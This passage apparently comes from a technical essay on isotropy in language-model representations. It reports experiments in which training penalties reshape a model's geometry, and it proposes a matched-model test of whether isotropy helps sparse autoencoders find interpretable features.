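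In Mickus and colleagues' experiment with word and sentence vectors, IsoScore fell during training on all four classification tasks. Its correlation with how well the classes were separated was −0.81 for the sentiment of film reviews, −0.88 for whether one sentence follows from another, −0.95 for parts of speech and −0.98 for broad categories of word meaning. They note that they haven't extended the argument to deep classifiers with nonlinear layers.

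The conflict isn't inevitable if isotropy means equal variance in every direction, since the four tight clusters in the earlier example had a perfect IsoScore. The conflict is worse when there are few classes, but a language model's output layer is a linear classifier with tens of thousands of classes. That is usually many more than the representations have dimensions, so their clusters could in principle fill every direction.

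At the Gaussian limit, representations cannot form separate clusters, because a Gaussian cloud has a single peak and no gaps. A linear classifier can still be perfectly accurate. In the French example, a flat boundary through the middle of the cloud separates the two classes without error, although many texts lie very close to it. But there is no empty space between the classes that would let somebody discover them without labels.

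### Changing a language model's geometry during training

Oskin's experiments show that training can change a language model's geometry considerably without much effect on its predictions. Oskin trained models with 125 million parameters on about 8.9 billion tokens of web text each. Some had a penalty on the angle between each layer's preliminary prediction and the final one, which pushes every layer towards the output. Others had this penalty only in the second half of the network and kept the first half at 90 degrees to the output. In some of these, Oskin also inserted a fixed rotation between the two halves.

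The table gives averages over the usable runs, or ranges where only two runs finished. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Effective dimensions are the participation ratio averaged over the first seven layers.

| Training | Usable runs | LAMBADA accuracy | Perplexity | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 of 9 | 0.266 | 19.2 | 24 |
| Every layer pushed towards the output | 6 of 15 | 0.258 | 19.5 | 14 |
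| Two halves, no rotation | 2 of 8 | 0.161–0.237 | 20.6–33.0 | 4–22 |
| Two halves, random rotation | 7 of 8 | 0.257 | 19.3 | 54 |
| Two halves, coordinates swapped in pairs with one sign flipped | 9 of 9 | 0.260 | 19.2 | 30 |

Models with 14, 24 and 54 effective dimensions predicted text about equally well, so standard benchmarks can't show whether a change in training has made a model more or less isotropic. Even 54 effective dimensions is far from isotropic in a 768-dimensional space.

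In an ordinary model, the MLP layers together added about 255 to the score of the predicted token. In the models pushed towards the output, they added about 9,103, and the attention layers subtracted about 8,113. This matters for interpretability because somebody who examined one layer at a time would see very large contributions that mostly cancel.

Oskin excluded failed models partly by participation ratio, so these averages leave out the runs whose dimensions collapsed most. The type of penalty also mattered. When Oskin instead penalized the difference between each layer's predicted probabilities and the final ones, at the same strength, accuracy fell to 0.191 and perplexity rose to 22.0.

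In a further experiment, Oskin drew a random set of axes before training and penalized any correlation between coordinates measured along them. If $M$ is the matrix of average products between those coordinates, the penalty at each of the first six layers is

$$\sum_{i\ne j}\frac{M_{ij}^2}{M_{ii}M_{jj}} .$$

Seven of eight runs succeeded. The off-diagonal part of $M$, measured by its squared entries, was 3 to 28 times smaller along the chosen axes than along other sets of axes, while perplexity rose by 0.4. LAMBADA accuracy was 0.265, about the same as in ordinary models. The effect remained after the five largest directions were removed, so it didn't come from a single dominant direction lying along one of the axes.

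Oskin suggests that researchers could choose axes for their interpretability and have a model compute in them. The experiment supports only part of this, because uncorrelated axes needn't correspond to features. In the two-feature example, the coordinates are uncorrelated at every angle, so the penalty on correlation would be just as low at 45 degrees as along the features. The more even the variance, the less this penalty constrains the choice of axes. To put features on chosen axes, the penalty would also have to reward sparsity or high kurtosis, and researchers would still have to check that the resulting coordinates were interpretable.

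### A test with matched models

Oskin didn't train SAEs on these models. Training SAEs on models that differ only in isotropy would answer the question much more directly than whitening a finished model's activations, because whitening changes the SAE's input but not what the model has learned.

A good experiment would train at least four versions of one language model on the same data, with several random starts each:

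- an ordinary model trained with Adam;
- a model without outlier dimensions, using the Muon recipe of Park and colleagues;
- a model with a penalty on uneven variance, such as I-STAR, throughout pretraining;
- a model with a SIGReg-style penalty on its middle layers.

The comparison should use checkpoints with equal loss, since a better-trained model may have clearer features for reasons unrelated to isotropy. Researchers would centre the activations, separate out extreme tokens, and train SAEs of the same size and sparsity on each model, then repeat this with whitened activations. If whitening both models' activations removed the I-STAR model's advantage, the gain would come from the scale of the inputs and not from different features.

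The most important measurements are how well SAEs with different random starts agree, how precisely switching off an SAE entry changes the model's behaviour, and how accurately a classifier trained with labels can read known properties from the full activations. If the classifiers remained as accurate as ever on the SIGReg model while its SAEs stopped agreeing, the features would still be there and only the unsupervised search would have failed. If the classifiers also got worse, the penalty would have changed or removed the features themselves.

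If the Muon recipe only removes alignment with the axes, SAEs trained on the model without outlier dimensions should do about as well as those trained on the ordinary model, and the slight advantage of native coordinates that de Varda and colleagues measured should disappear. Any larger difference between the SAEs would mean that the recipe had also changed the offset, the variance or the features. Park and colleagues trained models with and without the full recipe, which would be convenient for a first test.
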